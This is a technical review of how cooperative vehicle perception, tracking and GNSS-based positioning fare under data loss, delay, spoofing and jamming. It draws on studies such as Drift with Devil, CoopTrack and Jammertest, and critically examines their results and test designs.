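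One car with a standard lidar detector scores between 0.18 and 0.20 on its own. With 0.19 as the fallback baseline, CoSDH keeps 78 percent of its fusion gain, ERMVP 60 percent and V2VNet 7 percent. At a looser overlap of 0.3, V2VNet scores 0.32, below the single cars' 0.34 to 0.38. V2VNet also gets worse with more partners because they have to share the channel. Its AP at an overlap of 0.5 falls from 0.33 with the roadside unit alone to 0.23 with all three partners.

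Most of this damage comes from the size of the messages. To isolate the effects of packet loss and delay, *CooperScene* had each car send only a thinned-out set of the laser points on labelled cars. No real system could do this, because it would have to know where the cars are before detecting them, but the smaller messages fit within the link's capacity. The link still lost 38 percent of its packets, with a latency of 31 milliseconds, and detection remained worse than with an unlimited link. The latency matters little, because a car at 10 m/s moves only 0.3 m in that time.

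A packet loss rate of 38 percent without deliberate jamming suggests that tests at 30 or 50 percent are not extreme. But that figure comes from one type of radio with particular settings, and *CooperScene* attributes the losses partly to participants competing for the channel, so losses might be lower on a quieter road. The benchmark also scores detection frame by frame and does not measure tracking, so it cannot show how often such losses would make a tracker drop a car or confuse it with another.

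### Correcting late data

Sinopoli and colleagues treat a badly delayed measurement as a lost one, because a controller needs it in time. That wastes information if the tracker knows when the sensor took the measurement. The tracker can return to its stored estimate for that moment, apply the measurement and recalculate everything since. It can also move the reported object forward to the present:

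corrected position = reported position + reported velocity × delay

If the van is moving at 10 m/s and its message is 500 milliseconds old, the uncorrected position is 5 m behind. If the reported speed is 0.5 m/s too high and the van has been braking at 4 m/s² since it sent the message, the correction overshoots by 0.75 m, with 0.25 m due to the wrong speed and 0.5 m due to the braking. The braking error grows with the square of the delay, so the method works better at 200 milliseconds than at a full second.

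The correction depends on synchronised clocks. A 100-millisecond clock error brings back 1 m of position error at this speed. The correction also cannot add a pedestrian who stepped into the road after the sender's last image.

Networks that share features can learn a similar correction. *CoopTrack* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracks objects by combining the cameras of a car and a roadside unit. Each side describes every likely object with a small set of features for its appearance and motion. A network matches the two sides' descriptions of the same object, merges them and carries the result forward to the next frame. To handle late data, an added module learns from past frames how each object's features change, then uses the timestamp to predict their present values.

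When roadside data was 500 milliseconds old, CoopTrack lost 15.3 percent in mAP and 31.8 percent in AMOTA without correction, and 3.8 and 6.8 percent with it. Zhong and colleagues do not state whether these are percentages of the original score or percentage points, and elsewhere they use the percent sign for points. The difference is large, so the table applies both readings to CoopTrack's scores with the smaller of its two image networks, which the delay test probably used.

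| Condition | mAP | AMOTA |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 35.6 | 34.6 |
| 500 ms, uncorrected, if the losses are relative | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| 500 ms, uncorrected, if the losses are in points | 20.3 | 2.8 |
| 500 ms, corrected, if the losses are relative | 34.2 | 32.2 |
| 500 ms, corrected, if the losses are in points | 31.8 | 27.8 |
| Vehicle alone | 11.0 | 8.7 |

If the losses are in points, uncorrected late data pushed tracking well below the fallback baseline. CoopTrack stayed above that baseline without any roadside images, so half-second-old data would then have been worse for tracking than no data. If the losses are relative, late data still helped. Either way, the results support correcting the delay, because the corrected scores are far above those of the vehicle alone.

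### Why detection can suffer more than tracking

In CoopTrack's test, delay hurt tracking more than detection, but Wu and Bai (2026) found the opposite in *FFBL-COOP*. Their tracker combines a car's cameras with a drone's and corrects every position with the velocity formula above. They tested it on Griffin-25M, a simulated dataset, with drone data up to 200 milliseconds old. They compared it with SparseCoop, an earlier tracker that also shares descriptions of single objects, and with early fusion of raw data.

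| Method | AP at 0 ms | AP at 100 ms | AP at 200 ms | AMOTA at 0 ms | AMOTA at 100 ms | AMOTA at 200 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFBL-Coop | 65.3 | 61.6 | 59.4 | 68.8 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| SparseCoop | 55.9 | 55.3 | 54.0 | 50.9 | 49.0 | 48.6 |
| Early fusion | 60.7 | 56.4 | 50.8 | 67.0 | 64.0 | 58.0 |

With a delay of 200 milliseconds, FFBL-Coop lost 5.9 points of AP but only 0.4 points of AMOTA, perhaps partly because of how the two are scored. AP here averages results at four tolerances, which accept a detection within 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 m of the true centre, while AMOTA accepts anything within 2 m. If the corrected positions are off by half a metre or so, many detections fail the strictest AP test, but the tracking score barely changes. Early fusion fits this explanation too. Raw images contain no velocities to correct with, so a car moving at 10 m/s ends up 2 m out of place after 200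 milliseconds, which is the limit for tracking, and early fusion's AMOTA fell by 9 points.

FFBL-Coop's design probably helps too. Many cooperative trackers use one matching step to decide both where to merge a partner's data and which track the object belongs to, so a wrong match damages both. FFBL-Coop merges the data first and assigns identities afterwards. It also keeps a record of which of the partner's tracks correspond to its own. When Wu and Bai removed that record in a test on another dataset, AMOTA fell from 61.1 to 32.5, while AP fell by only 0.2 points. That test added no delay, so it shows that the record matters for tracking but not how much it helps with late data.

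### Why the two delay tests do not give a ranking

CoopTrack and the newer FFBL-Coop are more fairly compared by their losses with correction, which were 6.8 and 0.4, although CoopTrack's data were two and a half times as old. CoopTrack's loss of 31.8 is for uncorrected data, and Wu and Bai report no uncorrected run of FFBL-Coop to compare it with. They describe a setting with a 400-millisecond delay, but their published results stop at 200 milliseconds.

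The scenes also differ. CoopTrack's delay test used V2X-Seq, which contains real roads and roadside cameras. Wu and Bai found that both partners' cameras cover about 74 percent of the objects on Griffin-25M but only 22 percent on V2X-Seq. The car can use its own fresh images to correct a late message where the coverage overlaps, but elsewhere it has only the late message, so the same tracker could look more robust on Griffin-25M than on V2X-Seq.

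Without added delay, FFBL-Coop has a much higher AMOTA on V2X-Seq than CoopTrack's larger version (61.1 against 32.8), but that comparison doesn't measure how well either tracker handles late data. Running both on V2X-Seq at the same delays, with and without correction, would show which handles late data better. In Wu and Bai's test, which uses the same data and delays for FFBL-Coop and SparseCoop, FFBL-Coop loses more AP than SparseCoop but less AMOTA. It scores higher on both measures at every delay tested.

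Both tests also hold the delay constant, but on a real link it would stay constant only if the link could carry the data. The transfer times in *CooperScene* imply a capacity of roughly 1.2 to 2.1 megabits per second with one partner. FFBL-Coop needs about 0.27 megabits per second on Griffin-25M, before packet headers. CoopTrack needs about 0.45 at two frames per second but 2.3 at ten. At ten frames per second, CoopTrack would send data faster than a link like CooperScene's could deliver it. The delay would keep growing past 500 milliseconds until the sender skipped frames, which would leave gaps in the data as packet loss does.

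## What happens when position data are false rather than missing?

A false position can pull a track away from the truth while the tracker's reported uncertainty stays small. The damage depends on how quickly the false position moves away from the true one, how precise the other sensors are at the time, and whether any independent source contradicts the false position.

### A sudden jump and a slow drift

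This example reuses the van's messages, sent once per second, and the simple filter that is given the van's speed in advance. After a few messages, the filter's gain settles at 0.62 and its gate at 4.2 m either side of the prediction. In this example, the reported position ends up 30 m from the true one.

If a 30 m position error appears in one message, the reported position differs from the tracker's prediction by about 30 m. The gate rejects the message, and the tracker continues on its predictions, as it would after a lost packet. If the error grows by 0.5 m per second, it also reaches 30 m after a minute, but the gate accepts nearly every message on the way.

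This happens because the estimate follows the false position. Each update moves it by 62 percent of the innovation, so the innovation stops growing once that movement matches the drift:

0.62 × innovation = 0.5 m, so innovation = 0.8 m

The innovation caused by the drift is about a fifth of the gate. Once ordinary random errors are added, the gate rejects about 2 percent of messages instead of the usual 1 percent. After a minute the estimate is off by 29.7 m, but the filter still reports a typical error of 0.8 m. A filter that also estimates the van's speed is even more vulnerable, because it treats a steady drift as motion and the innovation shrinks towards zero.

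The moving average of innovations that Gammelli and colleagues recommend catches this drift, but late. The average has to cover about 27 messages before a steady 0.8 m stands out from the random errors at the 99 percent limit, and by then the reported position is 13 m off. A drift of 0.1 m per second takes 25 times as long to detect, about 11 minutes, and reaches 66 m. A test of false positions therefore needs two severity variables, the size of the error and how fast it grows, because injecting only sudden jumps mostly measures how well the gate works.

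### How much of a false position gets through

A second sensor limits the damage if the filter trusts it more than the false source. Self-driving cars have such a sensor for their own position, because they can match lidar scans to a stored map and combine the result with GNSS. If the filter weights each source by the inverse of its variance, the share of a GNSS error that enters the combined position is

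GNSS share = lidar variance / (lidar variance + GNSS variance)

With a typical error of 1 m for GNSS and 0.1 m for lidar, the share is 0.01 / 1.01, or about 1 percent. If the lidar's typical error rises to 2 m, perhaps because the map is out of date or rain scatters the pulses, the share is 4 / 5, or 80 percent. The table shows the effect of a 3 m GNSS bias in each case. The last column gives the result of the earlier chi-square test on the difference between the two readings.

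| Lidar's typical error | GNSS share | Error in combined position | Typical error the filter reports | Disagreement (limit 6.63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 1% | 0.03 m | 0.10 m | 8.9 |
| 0.5 m | 20% | 0.6 m | 0.45 m | 7.2 |
| 1 m | 50% | 1.5 m | 0.71 m | 4.5 |
| 2 m | 80% | 2.4 m | 0.89 m | 1.8 |

A bias in the position data does almost no harm when the lidar is precise, and the disagreement test flags it anyway. When the lidar is poor, most of the bias reaches the fused position estimate and the test no longer detects it. A spoofing test on a clear day with an up-to-date map therefore gives little information about how the same car would perform in heavy rain.

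### The take-over effect

The filter can then reject correct data. In the last row of the table, the combined position is 2.4 m off, with a variance of 0.8 m². Suppose the lidar now recovers and gives the true position to within 0.1 m. If the filter's uncertainty has not grown in the meantime, the test value for this correct reading is 2.4² / (0.8 + 0.01) = 7.1, which is above the limit, so the filter rejects the lidar and keeps following the false GNSS position.

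In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found this behaviour in real fusion software and called it the take-over effect. They mainly studied the positioning system of Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's self-driving software. It combines data from GNSS once a second, lidar map-matching five times a second and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, 200 times a second. A chi-squared test screens out suspect measurements.

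The first experiment measured the largest sideways error that false GNSS data could cause in the estimated position within ten seconds. On a four-minute recording from a real drive in California, the error stayed below 0.9 m, the smallest error that would take a car off a local road, in 76 percent of the ten-second windows, so fusion does protect against false GNSS data most of the time. But in 14 percent of windows, the error exceeded 2 m and grew exponentially, and in the later part of these windows the software was rejecting its own lidar positions as outliers. On an artificial recording with no sensor noise, the error never exceeded 0.08 m.

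To find the cause, Shen and colleagues compared windows with and without the effect. The odds of a take-over were about 21 times higher when the filter was already uncertain at the start and about 12 times higher when the lidar reported high uncertainty. Take-overs were less strongly linked to the size of the lidar's disagreement and had no significant link to the inertial measurements. These are correlations, but they fit the arithmetic above. Raising either uncertainty on the artificial recording also increased the error.

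The full evaluation used six recordings: the Californian one, plus three from local roads and two from motorways in the KAIST Complex Urban dataset. Shen and colleagues set two goals for the position error, "off-road", which takes the car off the carriageway (0.9 m on local roads, 1.9 m on motorways), and "wrong-way", which puts it in the opposite lane (2.4 m and 2.9 m). They measured success as the share of starting times from which the error reached the goal within two minutes. For Apollo, the success rate across the six recordings ranged from 97.0 to 100 percent for the off-road goal and from 91.1 to 98.3 percent for the wrong-way goal (the paper's abstract gives the lowest wrong-way rate as 91.3 percent). Successful cases took about half a minute on average.

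The KAIST recordings lack the map that Apollo's lidar needs, so Shen and colleagues substituted an ideal lidar that always gave the true position and reported a typical uncertainty. They also chose the local recordings on which the filter was most confident. Both choices should make a take-over harder, so perfectly accurate lidar positions alone evidently do not prevent one.

They also tried two other fusion systems on the Californian recording, one built from a published design and one that researchers at ETH Zürich developed for drones. The table includes a comparison in which the false positions were random.

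| System | Normal position error | Off-road | Wrong-way | Off-road, random positions | Wrong-way, random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.05 m | 98.0% | 97.0% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Published design | up to 1.91 m | 100% | 100% | 97.4% | 92.4% |
| ETH Zürich | up to 1.17 m | 100% | 100% | 95.9% | 72.5% |

The 100 percent attack success rates against the two extra systems are weaker evidence than they appear, because those systems' normal errors already exceed the off-road limit of 0.9 m and random false positions defeat them nearly as often as deliberately chosen ones. Only the Apollo results show that a precise fusion system can fail this way.

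### How far the finding reaches

The success rates above are also best cases, because Shen and colleagues searched for the settings that worked best on each recording and reported the results for those settings. When they chose the settings from four KAIST recordings and applied them to the fifth, the average success rates fell to 84.2 percent for the off-road goal and 80.7 percent for the wrong-way goal. These lower but still high rates are better estimates for a drive that nobody has analysed beforehand.

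The tests used recordings and a simulator, so no car drove under a false GNSS signal. Shen and colleagues assumed that the receiver accepts the signal and reports normal uncertainty. To account for the car's response, they also added Apollo's steering software and calculated how its corrections would change the lidar and inertial data. The success rates barely changed, to 97.0 and 93.9 percent. Apollo was the only production-grade system available to them, and they say they cannot tell whether other companies' systems have the same weakness.

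Three later "systematization of knowledge" (SoK) reviews discuss such attacks. In one of them, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) accept the finding but describe its cause differently. They write that GNSS takes over when the inertial sensor and the lidar are both uncertain, whereas in the original analysis, the cause was the lidar and the filter's own estimate. A designer who buys a better inertial sensor may not solve a problem that begins with poor lidar matches.

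In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) review 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars and list *Drift with Devil* as one of only seven that target fusion. Many of the other studies attack a single sensor, and some recommend fusion as the defence. Khan and colleagues find that these recommendations are often untested. Their own experiment combines false infrared and lidar signals, so it does not retest the GNSS result.

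In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trace how a sensor error travels through a vehicle's software. In their scheme, an error changes what the vehicle does only if it dominates the fusion step and then survives the later steps. The take-over effect meets the first condition. The steering test is evidence for the second, though only within Apollo, whose obstacle-detection software does not check whether the car is in its lane.

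### Drift, ghosts and mirror images

False data can also affect the tracking of other objects. Le and Le (2025), in *SpoofTrackBench*, simulated a radar that follows several flying objects and added three kinds of false detection:

- drift, in which the reported position moves away from the true one by an amount proportional to time;
- ghosts, which are detections with no object behind them;
- mirror images, which reflect an object's position across a line, so that an object 40 m to the left of the line appears 40 m to the right.

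They fed these to two trackers. Global nearest neighbour pairs each track with a single detection, while joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) blends all the detections inside the gate.

Either nearest neighbour or JPDA can be more accurate, depending on where the false detection lands. Suppose a track's predicted position is 100 m, with an innovation variance of 5 m². If the real echo is at 101 m and the false detection is at 104 m, nearest neighbour selects the real echo, while JPDA gives the false detection 18 percent of the weight and uses 101.5 m. If the real echo is at 103 m and the false detection is at 101 m, nearest neighbour selects the false detection and is 2 m out, while JPDA uses 101.6 m and is 1.4 m out.

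The published results are position errors in metres:

| False data | GNN | JPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 77.10 | 66.10 |
| Ghost | 66.25 | 77.05 |
| Mirror | 72.10 | 75.38 |
| Average of the three | 71.82 | 72.84 |

JPDA has the smaller error under drift, while GNN has the smaller error under the other two conditions. Le and Le explain the ghost result much as in the first example, saying that false detections inside the gate take weight from the true one. They attribute JPDA's smaller error under drift to the continuity of its Kalman filter. That explanation is less convincing because a drifting detection replaces the real one, so unless another object is close by, either tracker has little to choose between.

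The averages in the last row are calculated from the individual results. The paper gives an average of 72.48 m for GNN, but the individual results give 71.82 m. It gives an overall average of 76.24 m, but the six results give 72.33 m. The paper's overall average cannot be right because it is higher than the average for either tracker. The "normalized impact" the paper lists for each result is the error divided by 500 m, so it adds no information.

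The larger problem is that the paper uses "GNN" for global nearest neighbour in some passages and, in others, for a graph neural network, which learns how to pair detections with tracks. The discussion describes the same tracker as having both the hard gate of global nearest neighbour and the learned connections of a graph neural network, so it is unclear which method produced the results.

The results also don't include the trackers' error on clean data. An error of 72 m might come almost entirely from the false data, or the trackers might already have been 50 m out without it. The paper's plots of clean runs show tracks becoming disorganised where objects cluster, so some of the error was probably not caused by the false data. The results also lack a measure of spread over repeated runs, so the 11 m gap between trackers could be due to chance. The benchmark's plan is sound, since it labels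 every false detection and stores clean and false data separately, but its published results don't provide enough evidence to choose between the trackers.

### Random errors in shared positions

In cooperative perception, a vehicle needs the sender's position and heading, together called its pose, to place the sender's data on its own map. If the heading is wrong by 1 degree, an object 50 m from the sender appears 0.9 m from its true position. Many studies therefore test systems with random pose errors, and readers can easily take a good result as evidence that the system resists spoofing.

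*Assemble the Puzzle* reports one of the strongest results with pose errors. In its system, JigsawComm, each vehicle broadcasts a small map of where its sensor data are most useful. Receivers use these maps to align the senders with one another before merging any data. On V2X-Real, a real-road dataset, JigsawComm scored an average precision (AP) of 65.7 at a minimum overlap of 0.5 with random pose errors of up to 1 m and 1 degree. CoAlign, an earlier system that corrects poses by comparing detected boxes, scored 61.4.

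Without added errors, JigsawComm scores 66.2 in what appears to be the same configuration, and a vehicle without shared data scores 52.3. JigsawComm therefore keeps about 96 percent of its fusion gain when errors are added. CoAlign scores 63.4 without added errors and keeps 82 percent of its gain with them.

Within a single frame, a deliberate 1 m error looks the same as a random one. If someone fed a false GNSS position to one honest vehicle, its sensor data would still be genuine, and the alignment step might well correct an offset of that size. The test does not cover the ways deliberate errors differ from random ones.

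First, false positions can be much further out than random errors. If random errors have a standard deviation of 1 m in each horizontal direction, only about 1 percent of positions are more than 3 m out. A false position could be 20 m out, and the alignment step might then find no matching objects or match the wrong ones.

It also matters whether the error persists. Averaging over 25 frames reduces independent random errors of 1 m to about 0.2 m but leaves a constant bias of 1 m unchanged. Frame-by-frame detection scores cannot show this difference, so a test of bias has to score tracking as well.

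Several vehicles may also share an error. If one false signal shifted all their reported positions 10 m east, their positions relative to one another would remain correct. The alignment step would detect no error and detection scores would hardly change, but every object would be placed 10 m from its true position on the road map.

Finally, alignment relies on the map that the sender broadcasts, and a malicious sender could make that map fit the false position. Tests that combine random pose errors with genuine maps do not cover this case.

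A fairer test would hold each offset constant over a whole drive, then repeat the drive with offsets that grow. It would apply the offsets to one sender, then to all senders with every offset in the same direction, and score both relative and absolute positions. JigsawComm might do well when only one sender is offset, since one honest vehicle with a modest offset is close to the case it already handles.

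### Checking GNSS against another source

The usual defence against a false position is to compare it with one from a different source. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) describes a method for phones and vehicles, which often have two such sources. Wi-Fi and mobile networks give rough positions that do not drift. Inertial sensors measure movement precisely over short periods, but their errors build up over time.

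The method fits a smooth path to the most recent positions, while keeping it consistent with the measured speed and acceleration. It estimates how uncertain each position is and combines these results into one number. A detector raises an alarm when that number is unusual. Because the method needs only ordinary position and motion data, it can run as software on existing devices.

Liu and Papadimitratos judge a detector by three measures:

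- the true positive rate, the share of false positions that it flags;
- the false positive rate, the share of genuine positions that it flags;
- the detection delay, the time from the start of the attack to the alarm.

The method was tested on simulated driving data and on Android phones receiving real false signals. Its reported true positive rate was up to three times that of the methods it was compared with, at a low false positive rate. This is encouraging, but the ratio alone doesn't show how many false positions the method detects. If the other methods detected 30 percent, tripling that would give 90 percent, but if they detected 20 percent, it would give 60 percent and still miss two false positions in five.

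Even a low false positive rate can be a nuisance. At one check per second, a detector with a 1 percent false positive rate flags 36 genuine positions an hour. If GNSS data are false for one hour in every thousand and the detector catches 90 percent of false positions, only about 8 percent of the positions it flags would be false.

Waiting for three flags in a row would reduce false alarms but add at least two more seconds of delay. Simply multiplying the probabilities of single false alarms would overstate the benefit, because the causes of false alarms tend to last. A phone in a street with poor network coverage may have bad comparison positions for minutes.

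The detection delay depends mostly on how precise the comparison source is. Suppose network positions have a typical error of 20 m. A single comparison with GNSS then stays within the 99 percent limit until the two differ by about 52 m. A jump of 100 m would trigger an alarm at once, but a drift of 0.5 m per second would take 103 seconds to trigger one. Smoothing the path, as this method does, shortens the delay but doesn't remove it, and Liu and Papadimitratos acknowledge that gradual drifts can stay almost undetectable for a time. The check could stop a phone from placing its user in the wrong district, but it would be far too coarse to keep a car in its lane, where an error of 0.9 m is enough to cause harm.

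An average detection delay can also mislead if it covers only the attacks that the detector eventually caught, because it then leaves out the worst cases, much as an average position error leaves out lost tracks. Along with the delay in seconds, testers should report the share of attacks that never triggered an alarm and the position error when the alarm sounded.

For cars, Shen and colleagues suggest a more precise check. Many vehicles already have a camera that detects lane markings, and it could raise an alarm when the car leaves its lane unplanned. They did not test this, and they expect difficulties with worn markings and legitimate lane changes. They also point out that even perfect detection would not be enough, because the car would still have to drive somewhere after detecting a false position, and stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. The method for phones and vehicles provides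 a replacement position from the remaining sources, but it is only as precise as those sources.

### When the sources share a fault

All these checks need at least one source that is still correct. Liu and Papadimitratos assume that an attack may make network positions unavailable but does not falsify them or the inertial sensor data. Xiao and colleagues note that cross-checking in general depends on the same assumption, and that extra sensors do not help against electrical interference that spreads to all of them through shared wiring.

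A comparison measures the difference between two positions, so an error common to both cancels out. If GNSS and the network position are each 30 m too far east, their difference is the same as it would be without the error, and the detector raises alarms only at its false positive rate. More sources may not help. If two out of three share the error, a majority vote rejects the correct one, which is another form of the take-over effect.

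Two position sources that look independent can share an error even when only one is attacked. An inertial estimate that restarts from the last accepted GNSS position starts with that position's error. A lidar that begins its map search at the combined position may search the wrong part of the map once that position has drifted. A tester can find such links by falsifying GNSS alone and checking whether the comparison source's estimate also shifts. If it does, tests that use a separately recorded, always correct comparison source will overstate the real vehicle's detection rate.

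## What do open-air trials show that simulations miss?

Simulations usually test a system on interference and surroundings similar to those it was built for. In open-air trials, a model that identified interference almost perfectly in one part of a Norwegian island was wrong most of the time in another, and two drones meant to work under jamming missed their targets in Alaska. But these trials measure less than a laboratory can, and most test only a receiver, so they provide little evidence about complete fusion systems.

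### Jammertest

Most countries ban almost all ground transmissions on GNSS frequencies, apart from some military exercises. *Jammertest* (Gerrard, Solend and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest open exception, a week of authorised interference every September in Bleik, a village on the Arctic island of Andøya. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration leads the event, and the national communications, defence research and metrology agencies run the transmissions. Mountains shield the mainland from the signals, and the nearest neighbour to the west is about 1,000 km away.

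Jammertest began as a pilot in 2021. By 2025 it attracted 360 participants from 120 organisations in more than 20 countries, according to the European Space Agency's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest* (2025). They bring receivers, cars, drones, helicopters and ships. One area has high-power jamming and spoofing, another has the small jammers that people buy illegally online, and a third is for vehicle convoys. The local airport is used for aircraft on approach.

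The organisers jam with steady tones, frequency sweeps and noise-like signals. Their spoofing can be coherent, where the false signals line up with the real ones and then shift slightly, or incoherent, where they suddenly present the receiver with a different set of satellites. Coherent spoofing is harder to detect, much as a slow drift is harder for a tracker's gate to reject than a jump. The organisers also use meaconing, which retransmits genuine satellite signals received elsewhere. Antennas behind a mountain ridge pick up the signals and send them through optical fibre to a transmitter in the test area.

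Before the event, the organisers publish a catalogue of tests and a transmission plan that lists what they will transmit, where and when. Afterwards they issue a log that includes any deviations. In 2025, one series of transmissions raised the main jammer's power from −21 to 47 dBm in steps of 2 dB, which gives 35 severity levels. A participant could work out the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) at the receiver from the transmitted power, then build a detailed degradation curve.

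Few such curves reach the public, because the organisers do not collect results and rely on participants to publish them. A company whose receiver failed badly has little reason to publish, so the published results are probably better than the average. Gerrard and colleagues hope that surviving Jammertest will become a selling point. A claim to have survived would mean little unless it specified the transmissions and power levels, since the head of the event told ESA that the goal is to knock out every receiver at some point in the week.

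Jammertest 2026 included hundreds of jamming and spoofing attacks, according to ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway*. For two hours on 16 September, five Galileo satellites broadcast a new encrypted signal, and receivers on Andøya used it to calculate their position. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* calls this the signal's first real-world use for positioning. Encryption makes it much harder for a spoofer to forge a signal, but meaconing retransmits genuine signals, so success against forged signals does not establish success against meaconing. ESA reports a first position fix but no success rate, and the service still needs formal validation in 2027.

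### Trained in one area, tested in another

Heublein, Cortés Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025*, recorded signals in two of the test areas. Area 1, around Bleik's community house, had the high-power transmissions. In Area 2, a car park, the organisers ran many smaller jammers. The team used a compact single-antenna receiver and a four-element antenna array, which can also estimate a signal's direction.

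They used the event's records to label each recording with its type of interference. They then compared 17 neural network designs, training each to recognise the type of interference on 80 percent of the recordings and testing it on the rest. The table gives the percentage of recordings that the networks classified correctly.

| Receiver | Trained on | Tested on Area 1 | Tested on Area 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
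| One antenna | Area 1 | 99.6 | 37.2 |
| One antenna | Area 2 | 14.7 | 97.1 |
| One antenna | Both areas | 99.5 | 97.1 |
| Antenna array | Area 1 | 99.5 | 17.0 |
| Antenna array | Area 2 | 3.6 | 99.2 |

A developer who tested only in Area 1 would have reported accuracy above 99 percent. When Heublein and colleagues excluded the weakest jammers, the single-antenna receiver's accuracy within each area rose slightly, but the accuracy of its model trained in Area 1 and tested in Area 2 fell further, from 37.2 to 21.9 percent. Excluding those jammers may have changed the mix of interference types in the test.

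Part of the drop between areas comes from three types of interference that the organisers transmitted in Area 2 but not in Area 1: two kinds of chirp (a rapid frequency sweep) and a triangular sweep. A classifier cannot correctly name a type missing from its training data. These three types account for 1,798 of the 2,663 recordings in the antenna array's Area 2 test set, so a model trained in Area 1 could classify at most 32 percent correctly. It classified 17 percent correctly, about half of that maximum. Some of its errors may also be mild, since a chirp labelled "sweep" counts as wrong although the two are closely related.

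Missing types explain less of the result when the model is trained on Area 2 and tested on Area 1. Most of the transmissions listed for Area 1 are tones, noise-like jamming or spoofing, and all three also occurred in Area 2. The array's model still classified only 3.6 percent of the Area 1 recordings correctly, which is worse than guessing at random among eight types. The two areas also differ in jamming power, distance and reflections, and the study cannot separate the effects of these differences.

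Training on both areas restored the accuracy, but that result does not show how the model would perform in a third area. Even the scores within one area may be too high. If the random split put recordings of the same transmission in both the training and test sets, the network could have recognised that transmission instead of the general type. Holding out whole transmissions, or a whole day, would be a stricter test.

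### Simulated, indoor and outdoor training data

Heublein and colleagues also trained models on data from elsewhere and tested them on the Jammertest recordings:

| Training data | Correct on Jammertest |
|---|---|
| Ray-tracing simulation | 37.8% |
| Indoors, signal repeater | 47.3% |
| Indoors, amplifier setting 1 | 53.8% |
| Indoors, amplifier setting 3 | 57.4% |
| Open field | 79.1% |
| Indoors, amplifier setting 2 | 83.2% |

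All the datasets except the simulated one used the same kind of single-antenna receiver. Training on simulated data gave the worst results, which Heublein and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the simulator's versions of noise and radio propagation. But training on the best indoor data gave better results than training on the open-field data, and changing the amplifier setting changed the score by up to 29 points. How closely the training signals match those at the test site is therefore more important than whether they were recorded outdoors. A developer may not know which laboratory setting matches best until after a field test.

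Marata, Jaramillo-Civill and colleagues (2025) report in *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* that published classifiers across the field often score 95 to 99 percent, but perform well only on interference that resembles their training data.

Weather can also make a detector behave differently outdoors than in the laboratory. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* reports that an outdoor receiver measured less power by day than at night, because heat weakens its amplifiers. The detector needed a correction based on more than 300,000 readings, taken at receiver temperatures from 7 to 52 °C. A detector with a fixed power threshold might work on a laboratory bench but miss weak jamming on a hot afternoon.

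### Equal jamming power, unequal damage

Field recordings can also show how much of the jamming a receiver's processing will let through. GNSS engineers describe signal quality by the carrier-to-noise density ratio (C/N₀), which is the satellite signal's power divided by the noise power in each hertz of bandwidth. Heublein and colleagues estimate how jamming lowers it. For a receiver that passes the whole satellite signal, their formula is approximately

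effective C/N₀ = 1 / (1 / (C/N₀) + J/S × κ)

All the quantities are plain ratios, not decibels. κ measures how much the jamming and the satellite signal overlap in frequency. It is high if the jamming is concentrated where the satellite signal is strongest and low if most of the jamming falls elsewhere.

Suppose a GPS receiver has a C/N₀ of 45 dB-Hz without jamming. The table compares jamming spread evenly over 20 MHz to a steady tone at the centre of the satellite signal.

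| J/S | C/N₀ with 20 MHz jamming | C/N₀ with a tone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 44.4 dB-Hz | 38.9 dB-Hz |
| 30 dB | 40.9 dB-Hz | 30.0 dB-Hz |
| 40 dB | 32.7 dB-Hz | 20.1 dB-Hz |

The work on the low-cost detector uses 27 dB-Hz as the minimum for a healthy signal. At a J/S of 40 dB, the receiver stays above that limit with the wide jamming and falls well below it with the tone. A steady tone is relatively easy to filter out, so a receiver with such a filter might show the opposite result. A field test should therefore report the waveform and the receiver's filters along with J/S.

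Heublein and colleagues applied the formula to recordings in which the jamming power rose in steps. With noise-like jamming and meaconing, the estimated signal quality fell as the power rose. With spoofing, the estimate sometimes changed abruptly even at similar power levels, because the waveform had changed. These plots resemble degradation curves, but they show signal quality, not how far the reported position moved or whether a tracker lost an object.

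### Receivers and complete systems

The same limit applies to most of the evidence from Jammertest. Researchers measure whether a receiver keeps a position, or whether a model detects and identifies the interference. A fusion system could do better than its receiver because lidar or cameras can correct a bad position. It could also do worse if its filter rejects the correct sensor, as Baidu's Apollo software did in the tests by Shen and colleagues.

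In 2024, false signals at Jammertest made the systems of a rescue helicopter and a small plane record routes they had not flown, according to *O que acontece quando hackers conseguem enganar o GPS*, a Portuguese-language article that relays a BBC report. This shows that the false signals worked on real aircraft equipment. Testing fusion in a vehicle would also require recording what the inertial sensors, radar and cameras measured, and what position the combined system reported.

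### The Artemis trial in Alaska

In June 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which tests commercial technology for the US military, tested complete drones under jamming for four days on a range near Fairbanks. The drones had to find a target, track it and hit it with some accuracy. The trial was part of DIU's Artemis project, which is looking for cheap, long-range attack drones that still work when an enemy disrupts their navigation and communication. Albon (2025) watched the trial for Defense News and described it in *Jammed and confused*.

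Two companies took part. AV brought Red Dragon, which launches from a rail and navigates without satellites. Dragoon brought Sender, which takes off vertically. On the second day, Red Dragon repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and finally crashed into a hill. Sender flew past its target, hit the ground and caught fire. By the end of the trial, each had made impacts and come closer to its target, though DIU had expected more.

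Trent Emeneker, who leads the project for DIU, said it was too early to name a cause, because jamming and software bugs can interact. Suppose a drone finds its target in 3 of 10 flights under jamming. If it succeeds in 9 of 10 with the jammer off, jamming probably caused most of the failures. If it succeeds in only 4 of 10, the main problem is something else, perhaps how the software recognises targets. Albon's report describes no matching flights without jamming, so readers can't tell from it which explanation is right.

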